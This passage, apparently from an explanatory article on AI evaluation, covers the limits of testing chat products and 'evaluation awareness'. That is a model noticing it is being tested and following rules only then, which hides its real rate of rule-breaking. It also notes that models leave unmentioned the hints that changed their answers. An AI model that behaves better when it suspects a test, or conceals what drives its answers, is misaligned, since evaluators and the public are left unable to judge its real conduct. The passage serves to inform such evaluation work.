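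Testers can address this by testing the product people actually use and recording its version, settings and tools. That takes longer, because chat websites limit how many questions a user can send. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in three hours, and used a shortened set of 858 instead of more than 28,000. A company may also change its product without notice, so the results can go out of date quickly.

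### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model picks up on signs that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. A model can learn to respond differently to features that a test may have, such as an unusually neat task, an invented company or a well-known benchmark question. Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

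A model's ability to recognise tests matters less for a difficult mathematics problem, because knowing that it is a test doesn't give the model the proof. It matters more when testers want to know how a model usually behaves, for example whether it follows rules or admits mistakes. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and never breaks the rule when it recognises one. It will break the rule in only 1 per cent of tests (0.2 × 5 per cent), a fifth of the real rate.

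The size of this effect is hard to measure because a model may write that a task looks like a test without changing its behavior. It may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, just as reasoning models often did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

The main remedy is to make tests more like real use, with tasks from ordinary work, and to compare the results with how the model behaves after release. But real tasks can contain private information and are harder to score, and some failures are too dangerous to test for outside a simulation. A realistic test also becomes easier to recognise once it is published and later models train on it.
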